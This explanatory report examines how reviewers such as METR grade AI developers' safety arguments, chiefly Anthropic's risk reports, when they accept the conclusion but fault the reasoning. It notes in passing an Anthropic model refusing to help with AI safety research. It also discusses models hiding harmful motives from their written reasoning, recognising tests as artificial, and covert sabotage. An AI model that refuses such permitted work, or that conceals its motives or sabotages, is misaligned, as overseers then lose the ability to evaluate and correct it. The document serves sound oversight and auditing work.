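# Grading a safety argument whose conclusion is right but whose reasoning is invalid

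## What is a safety argument, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A safety argument is a set of reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written such arguments about nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and AI developers now write them about their most capable models. The conclusion, or bottom line, is usually a claim such as "the risk of a catastrophe is very low". Sometimes an outside reviewer agrees that the risk is low but finds that the argument does not show it, which makes the argument hard for a regulator or auditor to grade.

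### Safety cases and risk reports

The more formal kind of document is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) Safety cases come from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, assurance in energy and transport had mostly meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). A company that writes a safety case has to make that assessment itself, and the system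 counts as unsafe until the company argues convincingly that it is safe.

A safety case has four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible safety case for a current model. The objective is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The main argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This rests on smaller claims about particular dangerous abilities, each supported by test results. The scope allows for about a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

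A safety argument is shaped like a tree, with the conclusion at the top, evidence at the bottom and argument steps in between. The steps are easy to skip. A test score is not a reason to believe anything about catastrophe until someone explains why a model with that score could not cause one. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI framework in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

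A developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, relies on it. A regulator may also be the reviewer.

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks its models pose, with its reasons, and it can be much looser than a safety case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of harmful autonomous action by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company now commits to a report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide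 whether the assessment is adequate, and the board receives a copy.

Outside reviewers get a version of the report with few or no redactions. The public does not, because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Most readers therefore depend on the reviewer for part of the argument. Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a report covers models above a certain capability threshold and has significant redactions; in other cases, it is working toward one. Under the policy, reviewers comment on the strength of the reasoning and, separately, on whether they disagree with any key claim, so they can fault the reasoning without disputing any of the claims.

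One section of the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how a safety argument connects its conclusion to evidence. It addresses the danger that AI models could take over research and development and speed it up enough to upset the balance of power between nations. Anthropic concludes that the risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low. This conclusion rests on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating such work. In support, the report says that the model solved on average about 21 of 45 hard software problems. By Anthropic's count, none of 16 technical staff surveyed thought it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. But the model scored 0.613 on a suite of research tasks, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic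 would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher. That result is evidence against the claim, and Anthropic conceded that the remaining gap was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer in form to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, several of which have sub-claims.

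### Valid, sound and well supported

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, suppose someone argues that no model can explain a procedure that was absent from its training data, that this procedure was absent, and that the model therefore cannot explain it. This argument is valid, but its first premise is false, since a model can sometimes work out a procedure from related material. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true. The conclusion of an unsound argument may be true or false, and this model may well be unable to explain the procedure.

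People who work in safety assurance use "valid" and "sound" more loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, reproduced in its online guidance (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024), requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", where "valid" presumably means something like "well founded". An assurance engineer may call an argument sound when its premises and steps have survived every known objection, or "defeater". The conclusion of such an argument could still be false, because there may be objections nobody has thought of yet.

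Test results prove very little about AI risk, so it is more useful to ask how strongly they support a conclusion, meaning how probable they make it. Support comes in degrees, and several weak reasons can combine into a strong one. In the August report, Anthropic calls a certain kind of hidden, severe misalignment "very unlikely". The four sub-claims behind this conclusion are individually more modest, and two of them reach only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the four reasons are independent, but they provide much less support if a single mistake could undermine them all.

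### Twelve testers

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model will not help amateurs with some dangerous task. It recruits twelve people without special training and gives each two hours to get useful help from the model. All twelve fail. The developer concludes from this that fewer than one such person in a thousand would succeed.

Suppose that in truth a fraction $p$ of such people would succeed. If the twelve are a random sample and work separately, the chance that all of them fail is

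$$(1-p)^{12}$$

A model that would help one person in ten is quite dangerous, yet it would pass the test about 28% of the time.

The standard way to state what a clean result excludes is to look for the value of $p$ at which twelve straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

The test gives fairly good grounds for rejecting success rates above about 22%, the 95% upper bound, but not for rejecting any lower rate. The developer's figure is 0.1%, more than two hundred times smaller. To bring the bound down that far, the developer would need 2,995 testers who all failed, since that is the smallest $n$ for which $0.999^n$ is at most 0.05.

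All twelve testers would almost certainly fail (98.8%) if the true success rate were one in a thousand, and would very likely fail (88.6%) if it were one in a hundred, so their failure is very weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. A reviewer who began by treating every success rate from zero to 100% as equally probable would put the chance that the rate is below one in a thousand at 0.1% before the test and about 1.3% after it. A reviewer who knew how earlier models had behaved would start from a different estimate, but most of that reviewer's confidence would come from the earlier models and very little from the twelve testers.

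None of this counts against the model. It may be entirely harmless, and a harmless model would have produced exactly the same twelve failures.

The developer's evidence here is of the right kind but too weak for the confidence stated, and more of it would help. The argument could also have failed in other ways. If the developer had concluded from its two-hour sessions that no amateur could get help by working at it for two months, that step would not follow, and three thousand more two-hour sessions would not fix it, because they would measure the wrong thing. If one tester had got a working answer and the person grading the transcripts had missed it, the premise "all twelve failed" would be false, and careful statistics would not make up for that.

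The developer may also have had good reasons and left them out. For example, it might have removed the relevant material from the training data and checked that the model could not answer elementary questions on the subject, but mentioned neither in the document. Older industries distinguish between a safety case and a safety case report. In the guidance from ASEMS, the case brings together all the safety information on a project and the report is only a summary of it, so a report may omit reasons that the case contains. A reader of a published AI risk report may not be able to tell whether a missing reason was redacted, is in unpublished files or never existed.

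The same flaw can count as a different fault depending on how the argument is written. Suppose the developer adds the premise that if twelve testers fail, fewer than one person in a thousand would succeed. The argument is now valid, but nobody has any reason to believe the new premise. Which label a reviewer picks matters little, as long as the developer learns whether to collect more data, run another kind of test, correct the record or write down something it already knows.

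### Right and wrong conclusions, good and bad arguments

A safety argument can be good or bad whether or not its conclusion is right, which gives four combinations. Here they are for the claim that fewer than one person in a thousand would succeed.

| | Good argument | Bad argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion right** | 3,000 suitable testers all fail, and the true rate is below one in a thousand | Twelve testers fail, and the true rate is below one in a thousand |
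| **Conclusion wrong** | 3,000 suitable testers all fail, but the true rate is one in 500 | Twelve testers fail, but the true rate is one in ten |

The bottom left cell exists because strong support is not proof, so a developer can argue well and still be wrong through bad luck. With a true rate of one in 500, for example, three thousand straight failures would still occur about one time in 400.

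This report is about the top-right case, where the conclusion is right but the argument is bad. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, placed Anthropic's February section on automated research roughly there, though METR could say only that it agreed with the conclusion, not that it was right.

A reviewer can say no more than "agreed", because reviewers never see what the rows of the table describe. Someone with enough money could measure the success rate of amateur testers, but not the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe. A reviewer who writes that the conclusion is correct means that the evidence makes it probable, and some of that evidence may come from outside the developer's document.

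Waiting does not help much either. If the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a hundred, a year without one has a probability of 99%. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the probability is 99.99%. A quiet year therefore favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of only about 1.01. Confirming the one-in-ten-million objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues this way, at the standard used for the testers, would take some 30 million quiet years, with the system and its surroundings unchanged throughout. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, because it is a hundred times more likely under the one-in-a-hundred hypothesis, but it would not strictly refute a claim of low risk, since a disaster is still possible when the risk is low.

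The safety conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on tests, safeguards and reasoning about them. A reviewer who rejects the developer's argument but still accepts that the risk is low is relying on another argument, which can have any of the same faults.

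## What have reviewers done when they accepted the conclusion but not the argument?

The clearest published example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR had reviewed two other Anthropic reports in the previous seven months. It agreed with the company about the risk all three times, but thought less of the argument with each review.

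### From a staff survey to "very low"

Anthropic's argument about automated research has four steps:

1. A catastrophe by this route becomes plausible once AI can do nearly everything that people do to advance research in a key field, such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it can serve as an "early proxy" for the others.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research and is not very close to doing so.
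4. The risk of a catastrophe is therefore very low.

Nearly all of the evidence concerns the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release, that it relied mainly on its staff's impressions and the survey of 16 technical employees because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the test thresholds for a simple rule-out.

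The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a long task). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought it could, and gave some of their reasons. Staff said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task alone and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These comments are arguably better evidence than the headcount because they describe specific things the model could not do.

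### What was wrong with the survey

The worst problem was probably the list of possible answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 40% or at one in a million, and Anthropic could have reported the same result in either case. The survey therefore could not support a claim that the chance was very low, and surveying more people would not have helped. METR proposed adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

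METR also doubted that employees could estimate such a chance well, a problem that a "<1%" box would not fix. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people say in surveys about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about how much a model would improve with better tools when the respondents had barely used that model.

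The result Anthropic reported also differed from what five of the 16 respondents had first said. According to the system card, three had thought a drop-in replacement likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but it found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure and rated the issue minor.

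The follow-up could have skewed the result even without any pressure, because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk. People can misread survey questions in either direction. Anthropic would not have followed up with an employee who ticked "unlikely" while imagining too high a threshold, so corrections could move the total only towards "no".

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

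The survey's wording may have pushed people in the same direction. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a higher risk tier in Anthropic's policy. The table containing the crucial question had a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead some employees to understate what the model could do, but rated the problem minor.

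The question also covered only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out the word "modest". This matters a little because, according to the Anthropic system card, some respondents felt that Opus 4.6 would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding. On one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance.

METR also rated the small sample as minor, which seems right. The question wasn't a good one, so the number of answers hardly mattered, though 16 would have been too few for a better question.

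### Two gaps in the reasoning

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would have covered only AI research, while Anthropic's conclusion covers research in any field. Anthropic therefore needed to show that AI would automate AI research no later than research in the other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely true but found no argument for it. The claim isn't obvious, because finding software flaws, for example, might be easier to automate than AI research. Researchers can often test a suspected flaw quickly, whereas a result in AI research may take weeks of experiments to confirm. METR suggested several ways to fill this gap in the argument, such as comparing AI with human experts in each field or reporting low test scores in fields where the models are still very weak.

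METR's other objection was that AI does not have to automate research fully to speed it up dangerously. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, progress could become enormously faster even though they would not count as having fully automated research.

This omission is hard to explain, because the same section describes the dangerous capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic's argument addresses only full automation, though some of its evidence was relevant to acceleration. Staff in the survey estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, so a typical respondent felt about twice as productive. Anthropic remarked that this was more modest than in earlier surveys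 of its heaviest users, but did not discuss what it implied for the speed of research. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving. The pace seemed relatively steady over the past year or so, but Anthropic had "low confidence" in that estimate.

A better survey would not have closed the two gaps. It could have established that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating AI research, but the conclusion would still not have followed. In its grades, METR agreed that the model could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but marked itself "uncertain" on whether the first claim was enough to show even that the risk was low.

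### The evidence that persuaded METR

METR "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had only the evidence in the Risk Report. It relied instead on its own testing and on the public's experience with Opus 4.6. The testing included estimates of the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task the model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also shared information privately, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence.

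METR's replacement argument is reasonable. Many people had access to the model and would have liked to automate their research, so if it could generally do this, that would probably have become known. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against success by a company or government with reason to keep it secret, and weaker still against a speed-up short of full automation. METR did not say how far its evidence addressed its own objection about partial acceleration. It also did not investigate the proxy claim deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, although the conclusion it accepted covers every field. METR wrote a few sentences on its own argument and several pages on Anthropic's.

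Neither party put a number on "very low", either, so they may have agreed on the words while having somewhat different risks in mind.

The months of public use gave METR a good reason to believe in May that the risk was very low. But that use came mostly after Anthropic had written the February report, and entirely after it had released the model, so nobody deciding about the release could have considered it.

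### How METR grades an argument

METR grades each major claim in a report on three dimensions. Adequacy of information covers whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have resolved. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning and analysis support the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about how strong they are. The third dimension is whether METR itself agrees with the claim, and for this one it may use evidence from anywhere.

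The first two dimensions have three grades. "Sufficient" means METR found at most minor issues. "Significant issue(s)" means at least one issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about the claim or part of it, without affecting the report's key conclusion. "Critical issue(s)" means at least one issue is "severe enough to make us significantly disagree with the key conclusion".

This last definition makes the grade for the argument depend partly on whether the reviewer agrees with the conclusion. Two reviewers might find the same faults in Anthropic's survey and both decide that it shows almost nothing about whether the risk is very low. If one of them has watched the model in public use for three months and agrees with the conclusion on those grounds, that reviewer cannot call the faults critical. The other, who has not watched the model, may well disagree with the conclusion and so can call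 them critical.

METR said that without external evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have classified some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. It did not specify which issues. It recorded four significant issues and three minor ones in the updated version of its review.

The definition also prevents a reviewer who agrees with the conclusion from recording a critical issue, so even the worst argument for an acceptable conclusion gets the middle grade. A "critical" grade therefore mostly repeats information already in the agreement column.

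There is a sensible purpose behind the scheme. A board deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know which faults should change its mind about the danger, and outside evidence is relevant to that. But the grade for analytical rigour is then a poor guide to whether the developer's argument works. (Alternative schemes belong with the question of what regulators and auditors should do.)

### Two earlier reviews with nearly the same grades

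METR accepted both the argument and the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). The pilot report concerned harmful autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR judged the evidence for its main parts "rigorous enough in total to support the key conclusion". METR still had objections. For example, Anthropic had argued that a model hiding harmful motives would almost certainly reveal them somewhere in its written reasoning, and METR replied that a model might learn to hide them without ever writing about it. METR rated this objection significant but did not think the problem led to much risk, partly because of experience with earlier models.

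Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the pilot report, said that both METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. Bowman's team largely agreed with the criticisms.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* from March 2026 covered similar dangers from Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. For example, METR was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, in which case its good behaviour there might not mean much. It also thought that the staff survey, which Anthropic used again, would not reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR (2026) acknowledged in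 its summary that it would have been less confident about the overall risk if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR's grades for the main conclusion in the three reviews were as follows.

| Review | METR's opinion of the argument | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Strong enough to support the conclusion | Non-critical | Agree |
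| March 2026 | Several supporting claims weak | Significant issue(s) | Agree |
| May 2026 | Inadequate to establish the conclusion | Significant issue(s) | Agree |

"Non-critical" was METR's earlier name for the middle grade, and its definition was almost the same. METR therefore gave equivalent grades to an argument it accepted and one it rejected. The tables don't show this difference, but METR states it plainly in the text of each review.

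### Repairs, and evidence that readers cannot see

All three reviews came out of long exchanges in which Anthropic revised its report and METR dropped objections. In October 2025, an earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones.

In March, METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report, which made the repairs easier to follow. In the first review, METR objected that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, although earlier stages could also produce them. Anthropic revised the report, and METR raised its grade for the claim in question from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient". In all, the revisions removed two significant and six minor issues.

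The May repairs improved the argument much less. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the person who had not directly answered and to add the missing word "modest", so it removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated review. Removing them raised the grade for adequacy of information on the main conclusion to "sufficient". The two corrections only made the description of the survey more accurate. The faults in the survey and in the reasoning from it remained, and METR recommended that readers use the original review.

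In the March review, METR labelled some objections "resolved by private correspondence", so the public cannot examine why it dropped them. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models about refusing to help with AI safety research, and METR objected that nobody had analysed why. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately gave it some information about the cause.

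In another case, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR rated the lack of information about this scan as significant, then lowered the rating to minor after Anthropic privately described the results and the checks people had made. METR disclosed one of the private details, that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks.

Private information did not always help Anthropic's case. Anthropic told METR that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of covert sabotage than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. In the October 2025 review, METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first indicated that training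 had put negligible pressure on how Opus 4 expressed its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but completed only one interview before publication.

A reviewer who could not ask such questions would have missed that error. But when private answers can raise a grade, the grade partly reflects reasons Anthropic has not published, and a reader who wants to judge only the published document has to count the withdrawn objections again.

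In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's reasoning about the effects of a training mistake. Its reviewer found OpenAI's case very reasonable if one assumed the best about undisclosed evidence, somewhat worse if one ignored that evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" if one suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

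Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's March and May reviews, which it checked beforehand, mainly for confidential material. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and in May Anthropic redacted nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic ever used the veto. Still, if a developer blocked every unfavourable review, readers would see only reviews that agreed with it about the risk, which is all they see here. One safeguard was that METR could say publicly that a review was in progress, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared.

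The veto was still in place in October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They expected different terms in future. The same month, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its assessments.

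In the first published results, the reviewer knew much more than before, but outsiders could check less of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The passages redacted in March, by contrast, had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment" about risk, and a reviewer's judgment can also be opaque.

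### A critic who had only the public documents

Stein-Perlman (2025) had earlier criticized AI developers' reports without any private access, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He concluded that the test results published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support what the companies said about safety.

OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, which implied they could not yet do so. It published results from four biology tests of o3, which did well on one and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results were reassuring, or what results would have changed its mind. METR could at least follow Anthropic's reasoning from the survey to the conclusion and object to particular steps. Stein-Perlman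 often found a score and a safety claim with no argument connecting them, and could not tell whether the company had better reasons it had not published.

Stein-Perlman also suspected that the companies were underestimating their models. A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the right tools or has only one attempt, and users can often fix such problems. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

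Stein-Perlman gave no overall verdict on whether the models were dangerous, so agreement about the risk did not soften the criticism. The exception was Meta's claim, based on its own tests, that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with more effort to bring out the model's abilities, and the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thought that the model did not have dangerous abilities but that Meta's reasoning was "totally wrong". Under METR's definitions, a reviewer who shared both opinions could not have called the fault in Meta's argument critical.

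## What does a flaw in the argument show about the conclusion?

METR objected that Anthropic's staff survey could not support a claim of very low risk. That objection exposes a weakness in the survey but gives no reason to think the risk was high. A credible report that Claude Opus 4.6 had run a large research project alone, by contrast, would have been evidence against the conclusion itself. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished these two kinds of objection, and safety engineers have used his distinction to build a method for reviewing arguments.

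### Three kinds of defeater

Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can make it reasonable to drop a conclusion while keeping all the premises. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has good reason to believe that all swans are white. After seeing a black swan, that person must give up that conclusion, even though the earlier swans were still white. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds.

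A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. The black swan is a conclusive one. A weaker one would be a statement by Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. Herbert could be mistaken, but ornithologists are usually right about birds.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion. Suppose Herbert says that some swans aren't white, and Simon, who is very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's statement is then no longer a reason to believe his claim. But Simon has said nothing about swans, and Herbert may be right by accident.

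Other writers on argumentation later added the undermining defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence itself. In the swan example, it might be a reason to think that someone had misquoted Herbert. Safety engineers use all three kinds of defeater in eliminative argumentation, which grew out of Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction*. They list the reasons for doubting a claim and try to eliminate them one by one. Confidence rises as they eliminate doubts, according to Goodenough's *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015).

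The twelve testers can illustrate all three kinds. The developer's evidence was that twelve amateurs had all failed to get dangerous help from a model, and it concluded that fewer than one amateur in a thousand would succeed. A reviewer might object in any of these ways:

- **Rebutting:** another team tested a hundred amateurs, and eight succeeded.
- **Undercutting:** the testers had two hours each, and a determined amateur could spend two months.
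- **Undermining:** the person who graded the transcripts could not have recognised a working answer.

Only the other team's result suggests that the success rate is high. The time limit and the unqualified grader just leave it unknown.

One discovery can be more than one kind of defeater. If a reviewer rereads the transcripts and finds that one tester succeeded, this undermines the argument, because the premise that all twelve failed is false. It also rebuts the conclusion, because even one success among twelve testers would be very unlikely at a true rate of one in a thousand but quite likely at one in ten. A reviewer who finds an error in the evidence should check whether the corrected evidence supports the conclusion or counts against it.

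A rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false, counts against every argument for that conclusion, while an undercutting defeater damages only the inference it targets. On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it is undefeated. For example, METR undercut the argument from the survey about Claude Opus 4.6 but accepted the conclusion because of its own testing and the public's experience.

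### Why a failed argument does not show that a system is unsafe

Someone who concludes that a system is unsafe because the safety argument failed is reasoning like this:

1. If the argument is sound, the system is safe.
2. The argument is not sound.
3. Therefore the system is not safe.

Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. It has the same form as "if it is a raven, it is a bird; it is not a raven; therefore it is not a bird".

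An example from *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) shows the mistake in an engineering setting. A system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and the engineers argue that it will because its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. If the second part actually needs 4.5 milliseconds, one premise is false and the argument fails, but the total is 9.5 milliseconds, so the system still meets the limit. If the second part needs 6 milliseconds, the system misses the limit. Someone who knew only that the premise was false could not tell whether the system met the limit.

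The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built this point into the rules of a software tool for safety cases. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the tool rates each claim as true, unsupported or false. When a lower claim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported, never false. An ordinary defeater, or reason for doubt, has the same effect on the claim it targets even if the defeater is correct, since it may only call the claim into question. To get a claim rated false, a reviewer has to argue successfully for its exact opposite. A reviewer who wants to call a system unsafe therefore needs an argument that it is unsafe, and other people can look for defeaters of that argument.

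Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) write in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that when a defeater of the main argument holds up, the case "is unsound and must be adjusted", whereas the system only "may be flawed or even unsafe".

A regulator can refuse permission after a safety argument fails without committing the fallacy of concluding that the system is dangerous. The regulator may be enforcing a rule that developers have to show their systems are safe.

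A bad argument can also be some evidence of danger, if we have reason to expect a better argument for a safe system. When a well-staffed developer spends months on a safety case and still can't produce a sound argument, it may be because no sound argument exists. But the developer may also have been careless, or the science may be too immature for anyone to do better. Inferring danger therefore requires evidence that developers of safe systems usually manage to write better arguments.

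When an argument turns out to be invalid, people should generally go back to what they would have believed without it. If the safety argument for a pocket calculator is invalid, hardly anyone should worry. The same discovery about a new type of nuclear reactor would be alarming, because there was much more reason to worry about the reactor before considering the argument.

### When a defeater is itself defeated

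An objection can be wrong too. In Pollock's example, the white swans support the claim that all swans are white, Herbert's statement rebuts that claim, and Simon's warning undercuts Herbert's statement. The warning restores the argument from the white swans without any new evidence that all swans are white.

Rushby retells a similar case from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. We see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. If she is right, what we saw is no longer a good reason to blame Tom. But she has dementia and there is no twin, so we had good reason to blame him after all.

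In the example of the twelve testers, a reviewer might suspect that the chat interface was broken, in which case everyone would have failed regardless of what the model could do. The developer could reply with logs in which the same testers got good answers to harmless questions. That would answer the objection, but the argument would be no stronger than it was before the objection was raised. Twelve failures would still not rule out success rates below about 22%.

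If the objection is correct, the developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system. Bloomfield and colleagues call an objection a "defeater", and mark it "addressed" once those changes resolve it or "refuted" if it was wrong. METR dropped some objections because Anthropic's revisions addressed them, and others because Anthropic privately explained why they were wrong.

If Jones says it is raining and Smith, who is equally reliable, says it isn't, Pollock thinks we should withhold belief about whether it is raining. Likewise, if a safety argument and a rebuttal are equally good, a reviewer should say only that nobody has shown the system to be safe.

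*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, or objection to the argument. It treats this as especially important for dismissals, because reviewers can then audit the reasoning.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed their method in a 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, in response to the challenges that recent developments in the design and deployment of systems pose for assurance. Their 2024 paper deals mainly with conventional systems, such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants, but reviewers have begun to apply the method to AI.

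The method requires every reasoning step to be deductive: if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Many safety cases accept lower claims that only "strongly suggest" the one above. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a step is either fallacious or missing a premise, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. They state the missing premise as an explicit "side-claim". For example, engineers may argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each of its known hazards. The side-claim is that these are all the hazards and that the engineers have considered them both singly and in combination. Evidence for it might be that they diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

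A forgotten hazard undercuts the step from "we dealt with these hazards" to "the system is safe" if the side-claim is unstated, but contradicts a stated premise once the side-claim is written down. The danger is the same, but the developer has had to defend the completeness of the list, so a reviewer is more likely to notice the omission.

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate a probability only for arguments they have first judged sound. They worry that a single confidence figure can hide a flaw in the reasoning, partly because Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed ways of calculating such figures and found that all could give implausible results. With Bloomfield and Rushby's own early formulas, deleting part of an argument could even raise the calculated confidence, and they no longer recommend those formulas for general use.

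A sound argument must be indefeasible. Rushby took this criterion from epistemology, where philosophers had long puzzled over cases like this one. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If she learned this, she could no longer rely on the clock to justify her belief. A belief is indefeasibly justified when no new information would undermine its justification in this way. Nobody can be certain of that, so for practical purposes Rushby asks only that we cannot imagine any new information that would change our evaluation.

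Developers and reviewers search for defeaters, which are doubts about specific parts of the argument. Once a doubt is raised, the argument no longer counts as sound, and someone has to investigate the doubt. Developers are supposed to attack their own work this way to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI, treating the top claim as unsupported until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a "residual doubt".

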